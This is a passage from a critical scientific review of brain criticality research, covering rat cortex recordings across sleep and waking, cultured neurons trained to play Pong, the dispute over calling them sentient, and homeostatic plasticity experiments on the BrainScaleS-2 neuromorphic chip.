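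A rival explanation gives the main role to excitatory synapses. According to the Bernstein Network, a 2020 study by Wu, Gjorgjieva and two members of the Ma group (Hengen and Turrigiano) found that correlations between pairs of neurons weakened soon after eye closure and recovered during longer deprivation. In the accompanying model, restoring the correlations required synaptic scaling, while restoring the firing rates required a change in the neurons' excitability. Because avalanches depend on neurons firing together, the recovery of correlations could bring the coefficient back down without any mechanism that targets criticality. The two separate mechanisms would also explain why the network and the firing rates recover at different times.

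Recovery may not be uniform across the cortex either. Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, removed an eye from adult mice and followed individual cells by calcium imaging, which detects activity by fluorescence. Only some of the excitatory neurons regained their activity, and these had tended to fire together before the operation. Inhibitory neurons did not recover at all. Removing an adult mouse's eye is a harsher intervention than closing a young rat's eyelid, so the results may differ. The mouse results still show that an average over the whole network can hide differences in recovery between groups of neurons.

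### Drift during waking and return during sleep

Xu, Schneider, Wessel and Hengen (2024) used the same coefficient to study waking as a daily disturbance. They recorded cortical neurons in eight freely moving young rats for 10 to 14 days. The coefficient rose while the rats were awake and fell while they slept, so by this measure the cortex drifted away from criticality during waking and returned during sleep.

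Many features of brain activity differ between sleep and waking, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared periods of the same kind. In hours when a rat was mostly awake, the coefficient was lower if the animal had slept more during the preceding two hours. Neither the firing rates nor the irregularity of the spikes in those hours was related to earlier sleep. The time of day did not explain the coefficient, which did not differ significantly between light and darkness. In the dark, the coefficient increased with the time a rat spent moving about, but not with the time it spent awake and still.

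Xu and colleagues then kept the rats awake for 90 minutes. The coefficient rose from the start to the end of this period, with p-values of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the first half of the day and 7 × 10⁻⁴ in the second. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if waking had no effect. It does not measure the size of the rise, which did not differ significantly between the two halves of the day. Firing rates did not change as the rats stayed awake. The intervention is better evidence of causation than the correlations, although keeping a rat awake also exposes it to more stimulation.

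The coefficient was also a better predictor of when a rat would next sleep or wake than the animal's recent behaviour or its slow-wave activity. Slow-wave activity consists of the large, slow voltage waves of deep sleep, which researchers normally use to measure the need for sleep. In WashU's account of the study, Hengen draws a much broader conclusion: "The central purpose of sleep is to restore an optimal computational state." The recordings support the claim that the coefficient returns to its baseline during sleep, but they don't show that this is the purpose of sleep, because sleep changes many other things that could also affect the coefficient.

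Pearlmutter and Houghton proposed in 2009, before these recordings, that sleep tunes the brain for criticality. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, a modelling study, describes such earlier work as saying that sleep creates a safety margin from the supercritical state, which differs from returning the brain to the critical point itself. The study's own model is closer to the rat results. In it, external stimuli disrupt criticality, and spontaneous activity restores it from either side of the critical point.

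Firing-rate homeostasis could produce a similar pattern. An active, exploring rat probably receives more external input than a sleeping one. If its neurons keep the same average rate, m = 1 − h/r* must fall during active waking and rise again during sleep, even though no mechanism targets m. This would explain why the firing rates stayed constant and why quiet waking had little effect. However, homeostasis would have to act within about 90 minutes, and in the models it usually takes hours or days. Hengen, Turrigiano and others had also found in 2016 that firing rates recover from eye closure during waking and that sleep inhibits this recovery, so at least this form of homeostasis does not operate when the coefficient returns to baseline.

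### Conflicting evidence from other recordings

Human studies differ on the direction of the drift. *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* describes brain scans of 26 people at seven points during 36 hours without sleep. The measured branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08, which would make the sleep-deprived brain supercritical. Visual and sensorimotor networks changed most, while the limbic network stayed close to 1. The change tracked participants' ratings of their sleepiness but was largely unrelated to their lapses in an attention test.

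The brain's actual branching ratio could not stay at 1.08 for long, since activity would grow tenfold in 30 steps. The 1.08 figure comes from avalanches in a slow signal that reflects blood oxygen, so it is hard to compare with single-neuron spikes. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* is evidence of a move away from criticality but does not show the direction, because correlations should shorten on either side of the critical point.

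Reviews also disagree about whether waking or sleep is closer to criticality. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes recordings from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains in which waking was subcritical and deep sleep was closer to critical. The avalanches in those recordings did not pass the stricter tests for a power law. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* instead concludes that non-REM sleep is subcritical and normal waking only slightly subcritical. The ranking matters for proposals to use criticality as a marker of consciousness. The rat study concerns how the cortex changes over hours of waking or sleep, so it can be compatible with either ranking, and its coefficient cannot show which is correct.

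Other animal recordings suggest that how close the brain is to criticality depends on which signal is measured and when. Wang, Lombardi and colleagues studied bursts of two brain rhythms in rats, some of which had lesions in a region that promotes sleep. With or without lesions, and whether the rats were mainly asleep or mainly awake, the bursts had features that the researchers associate with self-organized criticality. By contrast, *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* reports that the cortex is near criticality only some of the time. It is subcritical when its neurons are desynchronized, which is associated with active processing and attention.

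### Criticality as a setpoint

In WashU's 2019 release on the eye-closure results, Hengen said that "one interpretation of this work is that criticality is a homeostatic end goal," but added that much work remained. Six years later, he and the physicist Woodrow Shew proposed in the review *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* that development, plasticity and homeostasis all converge on criticality because it is the best state for computation. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls it "the optimal computational state of the brain".

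Their case rests partly on the benefits of criticality. Gautam and colleagues, a group that included Shew, found that the rat cortex could distinguish the widest range of whisker stimuli when its activity was between the weakly and strongly correlated extremes. Natural selection could favour a mechanism that keeps the cortex in this state, but the benefit is not evidence that the mechanism exists.

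Hengen and Shew answer several objections in *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), an interview about the review. One objection is that no biological system can sit exactly at a mathematical point. Hengen replies that body temperature also varies slightly around its normal value, yet nobody concludes that the body does not regulate it. Shew adds that the benefits of criticality fade gradually as a network moves away from it. These are good answers. Shew also argues that, with thousands of parameters, criticality is a large volume of possible settings rather than a point. This goes too far for a branching network, whose critical settings form only a surface (the critical manifold described earlier), so the network still needs feedback to stay there.

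The cortex does not always look critical, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Hengen says that activity moves away from criticality when a rat presses a lever for the thousandth time and returns when the rat walks away. He explains that a well-practised movement needs a narrow, repeatable pattern, and that starting near criticality makes it easy to switch into one. This could be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both nearness to criticality and departures from it can count as support. Middlebrooks raises a similar concern when Hengen describes how consistently the results fit. To address this concern, Hengen and Shew would have to predict which tasks move the cortex away from criticality, how far and in which direction.

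Physiologists know which cells detect a change in body temperature, and that shivering and sweating correct it in opposite directions. No one has identified a comparable sensor for the branching ratio m, which a single neuron cannot detect. The coefficient's return after eye closure and after waking shows that something in the cortex is stable, but the regulated quantity could be inhibition, correlation or the firing rate of one cell type. Experimenters could separate these possibilities by also pushing the cortex to the supercritical side, for example with a weak dose of a drug that blocks inhibition, and by holding firing rates steady while they measure m. If the brain regulates criticality, m should return from both sides, even when that requires the other quantities to settle at new values.

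Shared signals are another possible explanation. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, whom Shew names among the recent critics, showed in a model that neurons can produce avalanche scaling when they respond to several hidden signals that vary over time. Closing an eye and falling asleep both change the signals that reach the visual cortex, so the coefficient could change with them.

The cortex may not have a single distance from criticality to regulate. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, imaged thousands of neurons across the visual cortex of awake mice and separated their activity into overlapping avalanches. They found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point, and those linked to arousal were closest. They also argue that a narrow field of view misses overlapping avalanches and makes the cortex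 look more subcritical than it is. Arousal changes between sleep, quiet waking and exploration, so a coefficient estimated from a few neurons could change because a different subnetwork had become active, even if each subnetwork stayed at the same distance from the critical point.

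## Cultured neurons connected to computers

Every part of a living cortex receives signals from elsewhere, so it is hard to tell from a recording whether the avalanches arose in the recorded tissue. A culture of neurons in a dish receives only the input an experimenter supplies. By connecting cultures to simulated environments, researchers can also test whether living networks move closer to the critical point when they have input to respond to.

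### Recording and stimulating a culture

Researchers separate cells from the cortex of rodent embryos, or turn human stem cells into neurons, and place them on a chip covered with electrodes, where they grow new connections over several weeks. Zhang, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures*, used a chip with 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 micrometres apart, up to 1,024 of which can record at once. They counted a spike whenever the voltage at an electrode crossed five times the background noise. Electrodes can also deliver brief pulses that make nearby neurons fire. In mature cultures, this direct response ended within about 10 milliseconds, and activity then spread through the synapses until about 150 milliseconds after the pulse.

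A computer closes the loop by translating the spikes into movements of a simulated object and sending the result back to the culture as new pulses. As with an artificial network, the researcher decides what the inputs and outputs stand for and can repeat a stimulus exactly. But nobody writes the plasticity rules or sets their hyperparameters. The chip does not measure synaptic strengths, and researchers cannot simply freeze them, as they can in a simulation, to see whether the network stays critical. Cultures also lack the layers and long-range inputs of an intact cortex.

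Recordings from cultures have some of the same weaknesses as recordings from animals. A thousand channels capture only a small part of a culture that may contain hundreds of thousands of cells. Zhang and colleagues also did not sort the spikes by neuron, so a neuron close to several electrodes may have counted more than once.

### Avalanches in maturing cultures

According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, neurons in a young culture first fire independently and later in coordinated bursts, and this change depends on NMDA receptors, a class of excitatory receptors. Tetzlaff, Okujeni and colleagues (2010) followed the avalanches through this process in *Self-Organized Criticality in Developing Neuronal Networks*. They recorded 20 cultures, each starting with about 500,000 neurons, at ages between 13 and 95 days, and measured whether large avalanches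 were more or less common than a power law predicts.

When the cultures were 19 days old on average, the distributions were approaching a power law. By 22 days there were too many large avalanches, which indicates a supercritical network, and by 36 days there were too few. At 58 days the distributions closely matched a power law. Every culture with a complete set of recordings went through the same sequence, although 36 per cent of the cultures were measured only once.

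This is better evidence of self-organization than the 2003 slice recordings of Beggs and Plenz, because it shows networks approaching a power law after departing from it in both directions. The evidence that they ended up critical is weaker, since it rests on the shape of the size distribution. That shape did not differ significantly between the 19-day and 58-day states, so a single recording could not distinguish a network that has settled from one that is still changing.

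Zhang and colleagues found a faster and simpler course of development in seven rat cultures recorded every five days from day 10 to day 30. Most size distributions were exponential at day 10, which indicates subcritical activity. Power laws first appeared around day 15 and became more common after day 20. In a second experiment, all 12 cultures had power-law-like distributions by day 30. At that age, Tetzlaff's cultures were between their supercritical and subcritical states.

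Some distributions at days 10 and 15 were bimodal, with a few very large avalanches separate from the rest. *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder* treats this shape as a sign of supercritical activity, so these cultures may also have had an early supercritical stage. However, Zhang and colleagues called a distribution bimodal if its largest gap between avalanche sizes was in the top quarter for the dataset, so some recordings would be labeled bimodal regardless of how the cultures behaved.

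Other groups have found that age alone does not determine a culture's state. *Complexity of cortical connectivity promotes self-organized criticality* (Pasquale, Pastore and colleagues, 2017) reports that cultures can be subcritical, critical or supercritical depending on their developmental stage, cell density and balance of excitation and inhibition. *Self-organized criticality in cortical assemblies occurs in concurrent scale-free and small-world networks* describes different dynamic states among mature cultures, and *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* also reports that cultured neurons do not always organize into a critical state. Cell density could explain part of the difference in timing, because Zhang and colleagues started each culture with only about 38,000 cells. Cultures often approach power-law activity on their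 own, but not reliably enough for an experimenter to assume that a mature culture is critical.

### Cultures that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultures of mouse or human neurons to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region delivered pulses that encoded the ball's position. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, represented its distance from the paddle. The paddle moved up or down depending on which of two sets of "motor" regions was more active.

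When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of pulses, at 100 per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organizing systems act to make their sensory input less surprising. If the theory applies to cultures, they should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable stimulation.

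In 20-minute sessions, both mouse and human cultures hit the ball more often in a row during the last 15 minutes than during the first five. Chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise and cultures that received no information about the ball did not improve. Kagan and colleagues then varied the feedback:

- **Stimulus:** the predictable and unpredictable pulses described above.
- **Silent:** a pause without any stimulation in place of the feedback pulses, followed by a restart after a miss.
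- **No feedback:** after a miss, the ball bounced and play continued, while the culture still received the ball's position.

Only cultures in the Stimulus condition improved significantly over time. Later in the sessions, the Silent cultures played worse than the Stimulus cultures but better than the No-feedback cultures.

### Criticality during play

In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) analysed avalanches in 308 sessions from 14 cultures, 192 during play and 116 at rest. At rest, the neurons still moved the paddle but received no input. The team divided the recordings into 50-millisecond bins and used three measures: the deviation from criticality coefficient (DCC) of Ma and colleagues, the branching ratio estimated with Wilting and Priesemann's method, and the error in the shape collapse described earlier. At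 criticality, the DCC and the error should be 0. All three measures were closer to their critical values during play than at rest.

They then compared the feedback conditions in further recordings from 41 cultures:

| Condition | Sessions | DCC | Branching ratio | Shape-collapse error | Hits per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 209 | 2.01 | 0.914 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Stimulus | 113 | 0.31 | 0.956 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
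| Silent | 119 | 0.22 | 0.970 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| No feedback | 95 | 0.41 | 0.960 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Like the cultures that learned with feedback, the No-feedback cultures had all three measures much closer to their critical values than at rest, but they did not play significantly better than resting cultures. The Silent condition had the lowest coefficient and the highest branching ratio, even though Kagan and colleagues had found significant improvement over time only in the Stimulus condition. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that criticality is not sufficient for learning but may be necessary. Its necessity is still untested, because no condition kept a culture away from criticality while it received useful feedback. The analysis also gives only one set of values per session, so it cannot show whether the change in avalanches came before any learning.

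The criticality measures correlated only weakly with performance. Across sessions, the correlation with hits per miss was −0.13 for the coefficient, −0.17 for the shape-collapse error and 0.24 for the branching ratio, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Habibollahi and colleagues pooled play and rest sessions to calculate these correlations. Because play sessions had both better scores and measures closer to criticality, the correlations could arise even if criticality made no difference among cultures that were playing. Performance was also only slightly better during play than at rest. A ratio of 0.90 hits per miss means that the paddle intercepted about 47 per cent of balls during play, compared with 43 per cent at rest.

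The statistical tests treated all 308 sessions as independent, although each culture contributed 22 on average. Sessions from the same culture resemble each other, so the very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

### What stimulation does to the measures

Unlike a resting culture, a culture playing the game receives pulses, which are structured and depend on its own activity. In the No-feedback condition, the pulses did not depend on the culture's activity, but the measures still moved towards criticality, so taking part in a task was not necessary. Habibollahi and colleagues suggest that structured information may be enough to produce the near-critical state. But none of their conditions delivered unstructured pulses, so any stimulation of similar strength might have had the same effect.

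Stimulation can also change the measures without bringing the network closer to its critical point. Each pulse adds spikes directly, and 50-millisecond bins are too long to separate these from the spikes they trigger through synapses. The pulse rate changes as the ball approaches and recedes, so the network receives a slowly varying drive. Priesemann and Shriki calculated that this kind of drive can imitate criticality.

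The branching ratios suggest that play and rest differ less than calling one critical and the other non-critical implies. In 50-millisecond bins, a branching ratio of 0.914 corresponds to an autocorrelation time of about 0.56 seconds, and 0.956 to about 1.1 seconds. With the 4-millisecond bins used for the animal recordings described earlier, the same times would give branching ratios of about 0.993 and 0.996. Both are within the reverberating regime and closer to 1 than the median of 0.98 in those recordings.

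The coefficient shows a much larger difference, but its high values are hard to interpret as distance from criticality. When Habibollahi and colleagues shuffled the timing of activity in the play recordings, which destroys real avalanches, the coefficient rose from 0.30 to 0.63, but the average at rest in the second set of recordings was 2.01. Resting cultures are unlikely to be further from criticality than shuffled data, so the high average may reflect poorly fitting exponents. If the size exponent is close to 1, for instance, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

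Two of the results are harder to attribute to the pulses alone. First, the measures also moved towards criticality when Habibollahi and colleagues separately analysed the motor regions, away from the electrodes that signalled the ball's position, although the feedback pulses reached those regions too. Second, the coefficient was lowest in the Silent condition, which had no feedback pulses, so more stimulation did not simply produce lower values.

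Habibollahi and colleagues place their cultures at the end of a spectrum where criticality requires structured input. The results of Zhang and colleagues conflict with this. In their second experiment, six cultures received five sessions of patterned stimulation while they matured and six received none. Both groups developed power-law-like avalanches in their spontaneous activity, and their development did not differ significantly. Differences in method may partly explain the disagreement, since classification by shape is a less demanding test than agreement among three measures. A moderate effect could also have gone undetected with only six cultures per group.

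Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simple form of processing needs criticality. They compared a culture's responses to the same pulse in two settings, one where it rarely interrupted a repeated pulse and one where it was among ten equally frequent pulses. From day 15, the response to the rare pulse was stronger, which they call deviance detection. The effect was larger in cultures with power-law avalanches than in those with exponential ones, but cultures without power laws showed it too. Near-criticality and better processing may both result from maturation, although the association between them remained after correcting for age.

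A better version of the Pong experiment would replay the pulses from one culture's game to another culture, and give a third group the same pulses in random order. Comparing these groups with normal play would separate the effects of controlling the game, the order of the pulses and stimulation itself. Recording spontaneous activity immediately afterwards would show whether the network itself had changed or only its response to the pulses. If firing-rate homeostasis regulates cultures, extra input should eventually lower the branching ratio, which rose during play, but 20 minutes is probably too short for that to happen.

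### Living neurons as computing hardware

Kagan and colleagues call such systems "synthetic biological intelligence". They suggest that living neurons could eventually outperform purely silicon hardware, and that a general form of this intelligence might arrive before artificial general intelligence. An improvement of a few percentage points at Pong is weak evidence for these forecasts. Several members of the group, including Kagan and Habibollahi, worked at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company with an interest in the technology, so replication by other laboratories would be especially valuable.

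*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the sample efficiency of the Pong cultures with that of deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns from rewards. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and it matters more for computing than whether a culture can play at all. Even a clear advantage for the cultures would not show that criticality produced it, because living neurons differ from artificial networks in many other ways.

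### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the 2022 Pong study says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require a culture to feel anything.

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, published in the same journal, thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) challenged the central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour, and defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had welcomed the experiment but described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

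Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary. They argued that ordinary words have narrow technical meanings in the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise", for example, refers to a quantity from information theory. They denied overselling the work but admitted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics named. They proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard definitions.

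A glossary would help specialists, but it would not stop other readers from misunderstanding the terms. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some writers apply "sentient" to anything that responds to stimuli, which would include plants, while others reserve it for beings with positive and negative experiences, the meaning that matters for ethics. The Ethics Blog describes a letter warning that scientists cannot expect a technical definition to survive when a word already has strong cultural associations.

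The experiments support sentience only as Kagan and colleagues defined it, and "adaptive" would have been a less confusing description of the result. The improvement at Pong and the change in avalanches are evidence of experience only if one already accepts a theory that links such behaviour or dynamics to consciousness.

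## Experiments on analog neuromorphic chips

Researchers can record every spike on an analog chip. They can also read and freeze every synapse, which they cannot do in a neuronal culture. Unlike a simulation, the chip is a physical system, with noise and with components that differ from one another. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a plasticity rule still works when no neuron follows its equations exactly.

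### A proposal from 2015

Srinivasa, Stepp and Cruz-Albrecht (2015), in *Criticality as a Set-Point for Adaptive Behavior in Neuromorphic Hardware*, argued that engineers should design chips that hold themselves at criticality, mainly because large chips are hard to monitor and tune. As components shrink, the number of neurons and synapses on a chip grows faster than the number of terminals for reading signals, and monitoring circuits take up space and power. Engineers therefore cannot observe most of a large network, let alone adjust each synapse. If the network returned to a useful state by itself, they would only have to choose a few global hyperparameters.

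Srinivasa and colleagues started from the simulated 10,000-neuron network of Stepp and colleagues, described earlier, and proposed repeating its hyperparameter search on a real chip. A computer would load a network, let it run, analyse its activity and try new settings. They estimated that the search would take fewer than 100 runs of 300 seconds, or about 8 hours at most. They did not report avalanches or other signs of criticality from a chip.

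Srinivasa and colleagues also mentioned unpublished simulations of a network that learned to tell patterns apart. The network produced avalanches and balanced its excitatory and inhibitory currents, which they thought strongly suggested criticality. Stepp and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the currents in their network stayed nearly balanced after the avalanche statistics had drifted away from the critical values. Srinivasa and colleagues expected a self-tuning chip to tolerate some broken components, but acknowledged that enough damage would force engineers to repeat the search, and that nobody knew how much was enough.

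### How BrainScaleS-2 works

Each neuron on BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, is an electrical circuit in which charge builds up and leaks away. The circuit's voltage is the neuron's membrane potential, so the chip does not calculate it as a computer would. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit sends out a spike and resets. Synapse circuits turn arriving spikes into brief currents. All the circuits work at the same time, so a larger network takes no longer to run as long as it fits on the chip.

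These circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. A decay that takes 20 milliseconds in a neuron takes about 20 microseconds on the chip. Researchers usually convert times to the biological scale, and the times below are also converted unless they refer to the chip's actual running time.

Heidelberg University lists 512 neuron circuits and 131,000 plastic synapses for the full-size chip. Each synapse stores its weight as a 6-bit number from 0 to 63. Processors on the same chip calculate weight changes and write the new weights, 128 synapses at a time. The plasticity rule is a program, so researchers can replace it even though the neurons and synapses are analog hardware.

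Manufacturing makes every analog circuit slightly different, and electrical noise makes each circuit's response vary over time. Calibration reduces the differences from manufacturing. Membrane time constants averaged 1.6 milliseconds (standard deviation 1.0) on an early prototype whose neurons were not individually calibrated, and 21.5 milliseconds (standard deviation 1.5) on the calibrated full-size chip.

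### A network of 32 neurons

*Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (Cramer, Stöckel et al., 2020) used the 32-neuron prototype to test the idea that external input sets a homeostatic network's distance from the critical point. Each neuron had 32 incoming synapses, about a fifth of them inhibitory. The experimenters varied the number of synapses per neuron, K_ext, that delivered random external spikes. The rest carried spikes from neurons on the chip, so a neuron had 24 internal connections when K_ext was 8 and none when it was 32.

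About once per second, the on-chip processor changed every weight w by

Δw = −λ_stdp·f − λ_drift·w + n

The first term weakens a synapse whenever a spike arrives shortly after the receiving neuron has fired. Its factor f shrinks as the interval between the two spikes grows, falling off over about 7 milliseconds. The second term is a slow decay, with λ_drift = 1/512. The last is a random number that averages 3/16. With weights from 0 to 63, decay removes at most 0.12 per update while the random term adds 0.19 on average, so every synapse in a silent network would grow to its maximum. More firing produces more spike pairs and therefore more weakening. The firing rate settled at about 20 Hz per neuron, even though the rule contains no target rate.

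This rule is only half of STDP, because it does not specifically strengthen synapses when spikes arrive just before the receiving neuron fires. Cramer and colleagues tried adding the missing half, but the network became unstable.

For each value of K_ext, the researchers started 100 networks with all weights at zero and let plasticity run for 625 seconds. They then froze the weights and recorded the activity for 104 seconds. Because the weights were frozen, the recorded activity did not depend on continued adjustment, but this does not settle whether a network must keep tuning itself.

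With few external connections, the internal ones became strong and the network fired in irregular bursts. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent near 1.5. The estimated branching ratio m approached 1 but stayed below it, and the autocorrelation time was longest. With more external connections, the neurons fired more independently. Changing the external spike rate instead of K_ext had similar effects, except that the lowest rates took the network past the critical point.

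### How close to critical the small network was

A power law over two orders of magnitude is harder to interpret in such a small network. In an avalanche of 100 spikes, the 32 neurons must fire about three times each on average. A branching process with m = 0.9 has a cutoff at about 190 spikes according to the formula of Kalle Kossio and colleagues, so even a clearly subcritical process would look like a power law over much of this range. Cramer and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential for sizes from 4 to 96 spikes. The power law fitted better at almost every level of input, including levels at which the exponent was well away from 1.5, so the better fit is weak evidence of how close the network was to criticality.

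The branching ratio, m, is more informative. Because the chip recorded every neuron, subsampling could not bias the estimate. Cramer and colleagues predicted the activity in each 5-millisecond bin from the activity in the previous bin and took the slope as m. They then compared the autocorrelation time implied by m with the one they measured directly. Across the experiments, the two had a correlation of 0.998, which they count as support for criticality. However, the slope is the autocorrelation at a lag of one bin, so the agreement shows only that correlations decay exponentially. This happens in branching processes, but also in some processes without branching.

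Cramer and colleagues also tested the response to six extra input spikes. The measured susceptibility was highest with few external connections, as expected near a critical point. But they divided the response by the square of K_ext to correct for the smaller number of synapses that delivered the extra spikes. This correction alone makes the same response look about five times larger at K_ext = 8 than at K_ext = 18. They also measured only the immediate change in activity, over about 2 milliseconds, whereas near a critical point the whole cascade should become very large.

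Cramer and colleagues ran the finite-size test in software rather than on the chip, simulating the same kind of network at several sizes without component differences, noise or 6-bit weights. When a quarter of the connections were external, the avalanche cutoff grew as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so doubling the network roughly tripled the cutoff. This is good evidence that the idealized model behaves like a critical system over the sizes they tested, but it does not show that the hardware would do the same. If m stayed at a fixed value below 1, the cutoff would also have to stop growing in a large enough network.

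The network organized itself in the sense that it reached the same state from different starting points. When Cramer and colleagues changed the input to a settled network, its branching ratio and task performance came to match those of a network that had started from zero weights with the new input. Moving away from the critical point took about 50 seconds of model time, and moving towards it took about 500, which the chip ran in half a second. But the researchers chose the input, which determined where the network settled, as in the model of Zierenberg and colleagues.

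### Which tasks benefit from criticality

Cramer and colleagues used reservoir computing to test the common belief that a critical network computes best. In this method, a fixed recurrent network responds to an input, and only a simple readout learns the task, by weighting the neurons' activity. Their readout used 16 of the 32 neurons.

The input was a single random sequence of spikes, divided into steps of 1 millisecond. The readout had to output the number of spikes in the last n steps for the n-bit sum task, and whether that number was odd or even for the n-bit parity task. Parity is harder because one extra spike always reverses the answer, so the readout cannot simply add up the contributions of individual spikes.

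The network did best well away from criticality on 5-bit sums and near criticality on 25-bit sums. A likely explanation is that the neurons' membranes and synaptic currents decay within a few milliseconds, which is slow enough to retain most of the last 5 milliseconds of input. Retaining 25 milliseconds of input requires activity that keeps circulating in the network, and this activity lasts longer when m is closer to 1. In a simple task such as the 5-bit sum, old input that is still circulating only interferes with the answer.

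The parity results followed the same pattern, but the best settings were closer to criticality. When Cramer and colleagues compared a near-critical and a subcritical network, the subcritical one did better at 5-bit parity and the near-critical one at 15-bit parity. Restricting the readout to four or eight neurons increased the benefit of being near criticality for parity, but not for sums. On NARMA, a task in which the correct output depends on earlier inputs and outputs, the best setting also moved towards criticality as the task became harder.

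Measurements of information support this explanation. With strong input, a neuron's activity carried a lot of information about the most recent input but lost it within about 20 milliseconds, while with weak input it carried less at any one moment but retained some for about 60 milliseconds. The total information about the input, summed over all delays, stayed roughly constant. By contrast, the information shared between pairs of neurons increased almost a hundredfold as the network approached criticality. A network can therefore score highest on general measures of information processing and still do worse at a particular task.

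This is a serious problem for Hengen's view that criticality is the optimal state for computation. It fits better with the idea that a slightly subcritical cortex can adjust its distance from the critical point to suit the task.

One important weakness of the comparison is that K_ext changes more than the distance from criticality. A network with more external connections also receives the signal through more synapses, which could by itself make recent input easier to read. Varying the input rate doesn't solve this, because it also changes the signal. A cleaner experiment would keep the input fixed and scale the internal weights to move the network towards or away from criticality.

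### A network of 512 neurons

The full-size chip allowed a simpler plasticity rule in a larger network. In *Input-Induced Dynamical States in Homeostatically Regulated Neuromorphic Recurrent Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from the Heidelberg group, Kreft (2021) replaced the spike-timing rule with one based on firing rates, following Zierenberg and colleagues. Input strength again controlled the autocorrelation time, both on the chip and in simulations.

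Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware*, then examined where these long correlations came from. Their network had 512 neurons, a fifth of them inhibitory. Each received about 100 connections from within the network and an adjustable number from 256 external sources, which fired randomly at 10 Hz. An external input of 0.7 kHz per neuron, for example, means about 70 such connections. After each 5-second recording, the processor changed the internal weights by

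Δw = λ·(ν* − ν)

where ν is the receiving neuron's firing rate, ν* is its 10 Hz target and λ is 0.47.

The 6-bit weights make gradual adjustment difficult. A neuron firing at 9 Hz would need its weights to rise by 0.47, but the smallest possible step is 1. Changing all of its synapses by a full step would also change its input abruptly. Cramer and colleagues therefore changed each synapse with a probability of 2.3 per cent, so about two of a neuron's 100 internal synapses changed at a time. The average weight could then change gradually, but the synapses ended up with very different strengths.

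The rule treats excitatory and inhibitory synapses alike. If a neuron fires too little, the rule strengthens both, even though stronger inhibition makes the neuron fire even less. The rule still works because excitatory connections are four times as common. The average excitatory and inhibitory weights ended up nearly equal, whereas the currents would cancel if the inhibitory weights were four times as large.

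The firing rate stabilized close to the target after about 200 of the 1,000 updates. Networks with less external input developed stronger internal connections. In the fitted relation, the average excitatory weight rises from about 8.5 at an input of 1 kHz to about 14 at 0.6 kHz. The whole process covered about 6,000 seconds of network time, which took 6 seconds on the chip at 0.1 watts. Simulating it on an ordinary processor took about 28 hours at 50 watts.

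Cramer and colleagues then fixed the weights and recorded for 100 seconds. The autocorrelation time was short at inputs above about 0.8 kHz but rose steeply at lower inputs, to more than 500 milliseconds, over 20 times a single neuron's membrane time constant. The theory of Zierenberg and colleagues predicts this rise, but the activity did not look like critical fluctuations.

### Switching between active and quiet states

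At low input, the network was bistable, meaning that its firing rate switched at random between two preferred values, one high and one low. The activity of a critical network would instead vary over a continuous range.

Random switching can produce long correlations by itself. Suppose that, in every 5-millisecond step, an active network has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling quiet and a quiet one has the same chance of becoming active. It then stays in each state for one second on average. The correlation between the network's current and later state shrinks by a factor of

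1 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.99

per step, which gives an autocorrelation time of about 500 milliseconds. No cascade has to last that long through each spike triggering about one more.

To test this explanation, Cramer and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to estimate which of two states the network was in and how often it switched. At low input, the autocorrelation time calculated from the switching rates nearly matched the directly measured one. Avalanche sizes did not follow a power law, and the tail of their distribution fell off roughly as the model predicted from the lengths of the active periods.

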